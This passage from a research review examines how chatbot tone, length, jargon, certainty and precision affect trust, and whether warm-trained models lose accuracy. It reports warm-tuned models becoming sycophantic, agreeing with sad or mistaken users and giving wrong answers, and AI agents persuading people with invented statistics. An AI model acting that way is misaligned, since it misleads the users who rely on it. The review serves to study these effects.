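The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. Its explanations were either general or tailored to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The arguments were the same in every version. The neutral assistant with general explanations lowered confidence in the experts the most. Making the assistant warm reduced this effect by about 7 points on the 100-point scale, as did tailoring its explanations alone. When the assistant was both warm and tailored, its effect was within 4 points of that of the neutral assistant with general explanations, and the difference was not significant.

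However, neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. A change of a few points in confidence may be too small to alter a yes-or-no decision. The experiment also had no correct answer, since the experts and the assistant both offered opinions about an invented project. It can therefore show that a warm assistant persuaded people less, but not that they became better at judging what was true.

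The effect on confidence is uncertain. When the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers, warmth alone no longer had a significant effect. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects somewhat bigger than the one they found, and significant estimates from such studies are often too high. The result may have occurred because people judging a budget want to be accurate and take plainness as a sign of competence. Participants rated the neutral, general assistant highest for competence (5.09, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), but these differences were not significant either. Another possible reason is that praise made the assistant seem to be trying to win participants over.

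The neutral chatbot in both experiments was far from machine-like. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7 in the first experiment and 4.49 in the second, both above the midpoint of 4. The experiments therefore compared a mildly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one. A terse, technical chatbot might do better or worse than either.

### Rational and emotional appeals

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, came closer to contrasting cold and emotional language. They had 360 past charity donors in the EU and the UK talk for three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each of the chatbot's eight versions was rational or emotional, optimistic or pessimistic, and authoritative or submissive. The rational versions appealed to statistics and research, while the emotional ones told personal stories and used more words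 for feelings.

Rational wording raised the chatbot's perceived competence by 0.36 points and lowered the perceived risk of dealing with it by 0.41 points, but did not significantly affect general trust. Its effect on perceived risk depended on the chatbot's attitude. Perceived risk was lowest when the chatbot was rational and optimistic, and highest when it was rational and pessimistic, perhaps because a stream of grim statistics is more alarming than a sad story. The pessimistic chatbots may also have failed to sound rational. In a separate check with 193 people, fewer than half of those who talked to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational.

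Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The amount did not differ significantly between rational and emotional wording. Participants who rated the chatbot one point higher for competence gave about €0.92 more, with other perceptions held constant. Even if perceived competence caused the larger donations, a gain of 0.36 points would add only about €0.33, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

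This experiment shows the clearest advantage for machine-like language of all the experiments on tone. It is still an imperfect test, because statistics and stories differ in content as well as style. The chatbots could make up figures, and participants who found the rational version more competent may have been responding to the apparent evidence. Competence is also different from accuracy, since people can think a chatbot is good at raising money without believing everything it tells them.

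In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated style from content more carefully. They asked 240 people to rank three company shares as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. In some conversations it adapted its manner of speaking to the participant's personality, and in some it adapted the framing of its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, but the underlying evidence stayed the same.

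Adapting the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Adapting the style did not reliably change rankings, and neither adaptation detectably affected how correct, intelligent or trustworthy people found the AI. The experiment matched style to the user and did not compare human-like with machine-like speech, but it is another case in which the AI's arguments mattered more than its style.

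Studies that measure how people perceive a chatbot, without controlling what it does, tend to make warmth look more important. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that perceived warmth, apparent understanding of the user's thoughts and feelings, and competence all predicted trust across more than 2,000 conversations. Such a correlation can arise because warmth creates trust, or because people describe a chatbot that has helped them as both warm and trustworthy.

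### Does the type of task explain the difference?

The experiments that compared a more human version of a source with a less human one had mixed results, especially once behaviour is separated from ratings:

| Task | Versions compared | Ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about sunscreen | Static page or unfolding chat | Chat seemed more objective | Not measured |
| Judging general knowledge | Static page, typed answer or speech | Conversational versions more credible, and errors harder to spot in speech | Not measured |
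| Getting information from a simulated model | Text alone or with speech; "the system" or "I" | Speech seemed more accurate; "I" did so in one context | Not measured |
| Diagnosing patients | Flat or expressive voice | Expressive voice more trustworthy, equally competent | No significant difference |
| Answering hard factual questions | Neutral or warm text | Warm chatbot seemed warmer | More agreement with the warm chatbot when it was wrong |
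| Judging a city's budget | Neutral or warm text | Neutral assistant shifted confidence more, unless explanations were tailored | No detectable difference |
| Donating to charity | Rational or emotional text | Rational chatbot more competent and, when optimistic, less risky | No significant difference |

Human-like presentation did best when people were judging facts, and less emotional wording did best in a request for donations, which is about as emotional as any task in the table. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred machines for factual tasks and humans for emotional ones.

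The two experiments by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang make the most useful comparison, because both added praise and emojis to otherwise neutral text. Warmth helped the chatbot that answered factual questions but weakened the one that argued against experts. This could mean that friendliness makes people suspicious only when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. The researchers suggest that warmth sways people mainly when they are uncertain and have something to lose by being wrong, and participants had nothing to lose in the experiment about an imaginary city. But the experiments also measured different things, as one recorded whether people adopted an answer and the other found an effect only in a confidence rating. A neutral manner does not always make people trust advice more, either. In earlier research that Yazan and colleagues cite, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser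 more even though its guidance was worse.

The results varied somewhat more with the kind of change researchers made than with the task. The most consistent gains for human-like presentation came from adding speech or the look of a live conversation while keeping the wording the same. When researchers changed the wording, "I" and warmth had small advantages in some settings, while neutral and rational text had small advantages in others. A chatbot could therefore gain credibility from both a conversational format and a plain, factual manner within it, but no experiment here tested the two together.

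These experiments also can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the type of change. In every experiment on format or speech, people took in information or made a diagnosis, while the advantages for neutral or rational wording came from attempts to persuade. To find out whether the task matters, researchers would have to test the same terse and friendly wordings in answers to factual questions, advice and persuasion, include wrong answers, and record what people do as well as how they rate the chatbot.

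## Brevity, technical words, certainty and exact figures tested separately

If readers find a terse technical answer more accurate than a friendly one, the reason could be its brevity, technical words, certainty, lack of emotion or exact figures, and some of these features could counteract others. Researchers have studied most of them separately, in answers from language models and in texts by human authors. They found some evidence that a neutral, fairly confident manner makes text seem more accurate, but none that brevity does, and technical words help only in some explanations.

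### Length

If brevity made answers more believable, people should have more confidence in a model's short explanations than in its long ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found the opposite. In their second experiment, 179 Americans each read 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The explanations came in three lengths:

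| Version | What it contained | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Long | The answer, how sure the model was, and a full explanation | 64 to 115 words |
| Short | The same, with the explanation in as few words as possible | 24 to 34 words |
| Bare | Only the answer and how sure the model was | 9 words |

Participants had more confidence in short explanations than in bare answers, and more still in long explanations. The evidence for both differences was strong. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and above 100 for short explanations against bare answers.

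The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 was moderate evidence against a real difference. Longer explanations therefore made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

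This fits the rule of thumb that length implies strength, but the experiment did not vary length alone. Going from a bare answer of nine words to an explanation of about thirty also adds an argument. Comparing long and short explanations tests length better, although the long ones may also contain more reasons. The bare answers were terse but not fully machine-like, since "I am sure that the answer is [A]" is in the first person.

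In the first experiment, another 122 people judged the models' ordinary explanations. The published example is impersonal, technical and free of hedges, but also long. The participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and their AUC was only about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities had much higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

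A short text can also seem incomplete. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 AI agents, each passing on the important parts of the message it received. A news article about library renovations shrank from 195 words to about 50. About 200 people read either the original or a version the AI had prepared for human readers at the end of the chain. Those who read the shortened version rated its information as less sufficient (2.86 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale) and answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. Their support for the renovations did not differ significantly. The shortened article had lost most of its details, so readers may have reacted to the missing facts rather than to the brevity.

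### Certainty

People tend to believe a terse answer less because it is short, but it also usually contains no hedges, which could offset some of that loss. Steyvers and colleagues tested certainty in the same experiment as length. They had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose at each step, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models.

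The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to whether the answers were correct. When they then kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore benefit from heeding certainty when it is a valid cue, although this result comes from a reanalysis of existing ratings.

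Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

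Confident wording may also discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one image and description of a social situation, together with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

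| Wording | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The wording significantly affected how many people reported an error, but not agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages in the table appear to include responses to sound reasoning, where reporting an error was a mistake. Participants reported errors about 58% of the time across the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone, well above any figure in the table. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there was one. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook some real flaws.

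The lack of a significant effect on trust also does not rule out that confident wording might raise trust slightly by hiding errors. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who reported it. If missing the error caused this whole difference, ten more people per hundred missing it would raise average trust by only about 0.11 points. The observed difference between hedged and confident wording was 0.14 points, too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

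The experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara suggests that more certainty is not always better. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight management, ranging from very hedged ("tentative observation") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). After 100 rounds of AI transmission, all ten had converged to a moderate assertiveness of about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants read one hedged and one assertive text, either both in their original form or both after transmission, and rated them on seven-point scales.

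| Starting text | Rating | Original | After AI transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Hedged | Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 |
| Hedged | Confidence level appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| Assertive | Credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Assertive | Trust | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Assertive | Confidence level appropriate | 3.65 | 4.41 |

Trust rose when the AI made the hedged text more certain, but it rose even more when the AI made the assertive text less certain, so greater certainty can't explain both increases. Readers may prefer a moderate level of confidence, or the AI may have improved the texts in some other way, such as by making them easier to read. The original texts were also unusually extreme, and almost any ordinary wording might have done better. Higher trust did not make participants more willing to use artificial sweeteners.

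Machine-like language usually states a fact without saying how certain it is, so "I am sure" and "definitely" are not typical of it. An earlier experiment by Mayweg-Paus and Jucks came closer to testing such plain statements. König and Jucks (2019) report in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* that participants read an online health article saying that something either "is similar" or "is presumably similar". Participants accepted the information more, and thought about it more deeply, when the wording was tentative.

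This seems to conflict with the finding that "I am not sure" lowers confidence, but that phrase means the whole answer may be wrong, while "presumably" may suggest a careful author who knows the limits of the evidence. The health article was also not an AI's answer, and people may interpret the same caution differently in a chatbot.

### Technical words

Technical words can suggest expertise, but they also make a text harder to understand. Earlier studies gave conflicting results on which effect is stronger. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tried to resolve the conflict in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The experiments did not present the explanations as AI answers.

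The first three experiments used explanations of different quality. A circular explanation restates what it is supposed to explain, as in "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A complete one describes each step: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the electricity discharges, and the energy is absorbed and re-emitted as visible light. A minimal explanation falls between the two. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with it. For example, one circular explanation attributed the light to colliding "charged leptons". Participants rated how satisfying the explanation was.

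| Type of explanation | Change when jargon was added | Change when jargon replaced plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and they were still less satisfying than plain minimal explanations, which a separate group of participants rated. Jargon also made all explanations except the circular ones harder to understand.

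Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. In a later experiment, participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon, and this partly accounted for their greater satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect, so readers did not need to learn anything from the terms. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but that does not explain the result on its own, because it did the same for complete explanations without increasing satisfaction.

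The effect shrank when participants tried to answer a follow-up question or explain the phenomenon themselves. After they wrote their own explanations, satisfaction with circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with those that had no jargon rose by 0.13. Participants probably noticed, when they tried to use an explanation, that they had learned nothing from the technical term.

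A reader can believe a claim and still want a better explanation, so satisfaction is not the same as perceived accuracy. But if the two tend to rise together, jargon could increase the perceived accuracy of a terse answer more than that of a long one. A terse answer often leaves out the steps between cause and effect, and a technical term may make the explanation seem complete.

Thon and Jucks measured credibility more directly, using posts from health forums. According to König and Jucks, readers found the authors more trustworthy and their information more credible when the posts used everyday terms such as "heart attack" instead of technical ones such as "myocardial infarction". Here too, the jargon added no explanation. Both terms name the same condition, so the result is good evidence that technical words alone do not always make a claim more believable. However, it concerns human authors,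 and readers may think a person who uses medical terms in a forum is showing off or failing to consider the audience.

Mathematics can have the same appeal as jargon. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two abstracts of academic papers, one about food sharing and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

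The equation raised the average rating by 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but its effect depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Change with the meaningless equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

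People who were used to mathematics may have recognised that the equation was irrelevant, although Eriksson did not test this. He mentions a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, so they are likely to resemble the non-experts.

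Eriksson's experiment was small and used only two abstracts, both from papers by human authors. Cruz and Lombrozo's evidence is stronger because they repeatedly found that jargon helped circular explanations, including in texts presented as social media posts. Eriksson also measured how good readers thought the research was, and a reader can think a study is sophisticated without being more convinced that its conclusion is true.

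### Neutral and enthusiastic wording

Enthusiasm made a human author less believable in the main experiment by König and Jucks. They showed 270 German university students a health forum in which a woman asked about combining brain scans with artificial intelligence to diagnose illness. A man replied by explaining brain scanning and describing a recent study. He introduced himself as either a university scientist or a lobbyist for manufacturers of scanning equipment.

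Both versions of his reply gave the same facts. The enthusiastic one also included comments such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" and called one of the study's results "groundbreaking". König and Jucks had expected these comments to make him more credible, but they made him less credible.

| Rating (1–7) | Neutral reply | Enthusiastic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the information | 5.11 | 4.48 |
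| Author's expertise | 5.44 | 4.90 |
| How manipulative the author seemed | 2.70 | 3.85 |

The difference in credibility was about half a standard deviation. The man's employer did not significantly affect the credibility of his information, which suggests that readers paid more attention to his manner than to his possible financial interest. Enthusiasm also made the scientist, but not the lobbyist, seem less honest and well-meaning. Readers may expect scientists to be neutral and lobbyists to promote their industry.

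The enthusiastic reply was longer than the neutral one, so length does not always increase belief. The extra words expressed the author's feelings rather than giving reasons to accept the information. They also contained most of the first-person remarks, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of sounding more personal. Even the neutral reply was not machine-like, because the author gave his name, greeted the woman and ended with "Yours sincerely".

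The largest effect was on how manipulative the author seemed, but this may not apply to chatbots in the same way. A person who praises a technology may have something to gain from it, while a chatbot that writes "Amazing question!" is praising the user and has nothing obvious to gain from the answer. This fits the idea that warmth makes people suspicious of a chatbot mainly when it is trying to persuade them.

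### Exact figures

Exact figures could make an answer more believable because people often round when they are guessing. A reader who sees "90.0 °C" may assume that someone measured or calculated the temperature. But an exact figure is easier to get wrong. A figure of 90 °C, rounded to the nearest degree, covers 89.5 to 90.5 °C, while 90.0 °C covers only 89.95 to 90.05 °C, a range one-tenth as wide.

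Suppose a model's temperature estimates are within half a degree of the true value 80% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over that range. They would be within 0.05 degrees only 8% of the time. Adding a decimal place therefore makes an answer much less likely to be correct to the stated precision, unless the model adds it only when it has better information. A reader who finds the exact figure more believable is in effect assuming that the model adds the decimal place only in those cases.

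Research on persuasion provides some indirect evidence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies that appeared up to October 2025, describes an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which AI agents supported their arguments with plausible invented statistics. In debates personalised for each user, these agents changed people's positions more successfully than standard human arguments did. This suggests that people do not reliably reject invented figures, but the statistics may not be what persuaded them, because the AI's arguments were also personalised and may have been better in other ways.

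A statistic is not necessarily exact. A model can invent the claim that 70% of residents support a plan as easily as it can invent 69.7%. The rational charity chatbots cited statistics, but the researchers did not vary how exact these were. Eriksson's equation made a text look more technical, but it contained only symbols and no measurements.

None of these experiments tests precision itself. To do so, researchers could give different readers the same temperature as "about 90 °C", "90 °C" or "90.0 °C" and ask how likely it is to be correct. They would also need to include wrong temperatures, to find out whether an extra decimal place makes readers less likely to notice errors. They could also ask readers how large an error they would still count as correct, to see whether they notice that the exact figure is a stronger claim.

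### Combining the features

To test machine-like language as a whole, researchers would have to show readers both right and wrong answers, with and without terse technical wording. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a related design. An AI called Theta answered questions correctly or incorrectly, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources, and the researchers recorded whether participants' own final answers were correct. Leaving out the explanation makes an answer shorter, but the experiment did not compare technical with everyday wording.

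No direct test of terse technical answers is available, and adding up the results for their separate features would not reliably predict their effect, because experiments show that the effect of jargon depends on the explanation. Replacing plain words with jargon raised satisfaction by 0.40 points for circular explanations and lowered it by 0.39 points for complete ones. The average effect is close to zero, which does not describe either type. Because shortening an explanation can make it less complete, the effect of technical words may depend on how terse the answer is.

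The features also overlap. Changing "about 90 °C" to "90.0 °C" removes a hedge and adds a decimal place, and cutting an answer to a few words may remove its reasons as well as its pleasantries. The enthusiastic forum reply was more emotional, more personal and longer than the neutral one. Adding separate effects for length, certainty and emotion to predict how people would respond to a terse answer could therefore count the same change twice.

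The results also cannot be converted to a common scale. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be correct, Cruz and Lombrozo asked how satisfying an explanation was, and Eriksson asked about the quality of research. Several studies also concerned human authors, whose choice of words may be better evidence of their motives and training than a chatbot's is.

Even a reliable estimate of the average effect would not be enough, because a style can affect belief in right and wrong answers differently. Suppose one style raises belief in right answers by 15 percentage points and in wrong answers by 5, while another does the reverse. If half the answers are right, both styles raise average belief by 10 points, but the first helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones and the second makes this harder.

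An experiment on all four features together would be large but feasible. Length, vocabulary, certainty and precision, with two settings each, give 16 wordings, or 32 versions once each wording has a right and a wrong answer. Each participant could judge 32 different questions, one in each version, which is fewer than the 40 that Steyvers and colleagues gave each participant. A smaller experiment could start with a terse technical answer and change one feature at a time, such as by adding a hedge or using an everyday word, to find which change affects belief most.

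## Whether a plain manner goes with accuracy in language models

Readers who trust plain answers more would be partly right if plain-speaking models made fewer mistakes. In the most direct test, researchers retrained the same models to be warmer or colder and counted their errors. Warm training made the models less accurate, while cold training mostly did not. A later experiment suggests that retraining can reduce accuracy whatever the tone. Brevity is separate from tone, and in some tests it makes models less accurate.

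### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sorted these by type of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing, and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers.

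GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The researchers compared 50 of the new answers with the originals. They fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama-8B and Llama-70B from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B from Alibaba, and GPT-4o itself. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The retrained models sounded warmer to human raters and scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth.

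The original and warm models then answered questions from four sets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions, here reworded as if a relative of the patient were asking. The fourth set has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of it.

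Warm training raised the share of wrong answers by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and in a press release Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) called warm chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". These higher figures seem to describe particular models and situations. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists the results for each model:

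| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after warm training | Change | Change when the user was sad | Change when the user was sad and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7% | 70.5% | −0.2 | −13.0 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0% | 67.9% | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 73.0% | −9.7 | −20.8 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 78.5% | 73.7% | −4.8 | −11.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 87.8% | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.9 |

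For the last two columns, the researchers added a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and in the last column the user also suggested a wrong answer. Across all models, the accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user was sad. It widened to 11 points when the user was mistaken, for instance in thinking the capital of France was London. But the models differed a great deal. The gap shrank for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small when the user was sad, and the warm Llama-8B was almost as accurate as the original unless the user was sad or mistaken.

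In a summary for the public, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example of a warm model's error. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The warm models did about as well as before on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and on school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm training changed how the larger models answered in conversation, but it doesn't seem to have erased what they knew. One possible reason for the change is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit picks up the other.

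The researchers left refusals out of the scores for every set except disinformation, which may have slightly enlarged the gap. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical questions and the warm version only 50, and Llama-8B changed in much the same way. If both original Llama models refused mainly hard questions, their MedQA scores would be a few points too high. The other three models rarely refused medical questions in either version, so refusals can't explain their losses.

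### Training models to be colder

Fine-tuning can harm a model regardless of the examples used. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a "cold" style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. GPT-4o wrote the cold answers by removing reassurance, exclamation marks and words such as "we" from the warm ones, again with instructions to keep the facts.

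The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. The 2025 version gives accuracy for two of the models:

| Situation | Llama-70B: original | Cold | Warm | Qwen-32B: original | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
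| Question alone | 78% | 85% | 74% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| User sad | 79% | 83% | 67% | 82% | 81% | 61% |
| User wrong | 72% | 78% | 67% | 79% | 79% | 66% |
| User sad and wrong | 72% | 76% | 62% | 77% | 77% | 49% |

After cold training, Qwen-32B's accuracy stayed within about a point of its original level in every situation, and GPT-4o's also stayed close to its original level. Only Llama-70B clearly improved, by 4 to 8 points. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that warm training lowers accuracy than that cold training raises it.

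Even Llama-70B's improvement may have little to do with coldness. In another test, the researchers instructed the model to be warm instead of retraining it. Its accuracy on questions alone rose from 78% to 83%, more than half the gain from cold training. The same instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points, and by 9 when the user was wrong. Almost any change in how Llama-70B answered might have improved its accuracy.

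The cold control rules out the explanation that GPT-4o introduced factual mistakes when it made the answers warmer. GPT-4o made the cold answers from the warm ones, so they would have inherited many of those mistakes, and models trained on them should have become less accurate too.

The control has gaps, however. The researchers did not train cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, whose warm version lost the most accuracy on questions alone. They also trained the cold GPT-4o with a lower learning-rate multiplier than the warm one (0.1 instead of 0.25) because its training was unstable. The learning rate sets how much a model changes at each training step, so the cold GPT-4o may have kept its accuracy partly because it changed less. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth.

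The cold style covers only part of the machine-like register. It is impersonal, unemotional and fairly brief, but GPT-4o was not told to add technical words or exact figures, so the experiment is no evidence that answers with jargon or extra decimal places are more likely to be right.

The results do not favour short answers either, since longer ones were slightly more accurate, with 0.32 points fewer errors for every extra 100 characters. The warm models wrote less than the original ones, averaging 734 characters against 877, but this explains less than half a point of their higher error rate. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 6.99 points. The marking may also have favoured long answers, because GPT-4o had instructions to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the correct one.

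### Retraining without a change of tone

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and the University of British Columbia challenged the idea that warmth was to blame. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argue that a warm model should be compared with one retrained on the same conversations in their original wording. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions: one with ChatGPT's original answers, one with warm answers, and one in which the tone depended on the request. They then retrained Llama, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 8 billion parameters, separately on each set.

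Retraining on the original answers did about as much damage as retraining on the warm ones. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three sets of factual questions that both teams used:

| Question set | Llama: original wording | Llama: warm | Qwen3: original wording | Qwen3: warm | DeepSeek: original wording | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
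| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original wording and 5.9 with warm wording, so warmth did not increase the loss on average. DeepSeek's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% with the original wording and to 59% with warm wording.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of this to a mismatch between training and testing. The training conversations were long exchanges on many subjects, while the tests consisted of single questions about facts and reasoning. A model that adapts to such conversations can get worse at answering such questions. This would be especially likely for DeepSeek-R1, because its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering, and the donated ChatGPT answers contain no such reasoning.

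### How far the cold models answer this

If mismatched conversations had caused the losses in the Oxford experiment, the cold models should have lost accuracy too, because they learned from the same conversations. Qwen-32B and Llama-70B also went through identical training in both styles, but Qwen-32B lost 10 points with warm answers and about 1 with cold ones. The mismatch alone can't produce that difference, and the reply does not overturn the original finding for these two models.

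The comparison does have a weakness, because retraining might have lowered the models' accuracy while the cold style raised it again, making the cold models look unharmed. Checking this would require a model retrained on the original wording, which the Oxford team did not include. Part of the accuracy loss that now seems due to warmth might therefore be due to retraining.

The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain their results:

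| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Models with a control | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Three models with 8 billion parameters |
| Control | Cold answers | Original answers |
| Form of the test | Answers in the model's own words | Multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, exact wording for TriviaQA |

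Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total as the first team did, and changed them more at each step. Their models were also smaller, and small models may lose other abilities more easily when they learn something new. Their training was therefore more likely to damage the models, whatever the tone.

Their tests also left less room for warmth to reduce accuracy, because a model that only has to choose between two options can't soften a correction or add reassurance. The warm models in the Oxford experiment also did well on multiple-choice questions, but they were less accurate when they could answer freely.

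Llama-8B is the only model that both teams retrained, and their results for it nearly agree. In the Oxford experiment it lost only 0.2 points on questions alone, and in the later experiment retraining on warm answers harmed it little more than retraining on the original answers did. Its large losses in the Oxford experiment came when users were sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues did not ask emotional questions of the models they had retrained on the donated conversations. They did test agreement with users, but on philosophical and political opinions, which have no correct answers. Llama already agreed with the user 96% of the time before any retraining, so the test could hardly have detected an increase.

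The most likely explanation is that retraining on mismatched conversations harms small models whatever the tone of those conversations, and that warm training does additional harm to some larger models, especially when users are sad or wrong. To test this, researchers would need to retrain small and large models on original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations, then let the models answer freely.

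### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues also tried to make warm training less harmful. They assembled 4,803 examples closer to the tests and assigned a tone to each subject: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they made another version in which every answer was warm.

Even the version that was warm throughout barely reduced factual accuracy. Scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, neither of which had supplied training examples, fell by at most 3 points in any of the three models. Warm training therefore need not make a model much worse at facts. But this training was less than a third as long as the training on donated conversations, so the models had less chance to forget things. Shi and colleagues did not train a version with neutral answers on these examples, so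 the benefit of better-matched subjects can't be separated from that of shorter training.

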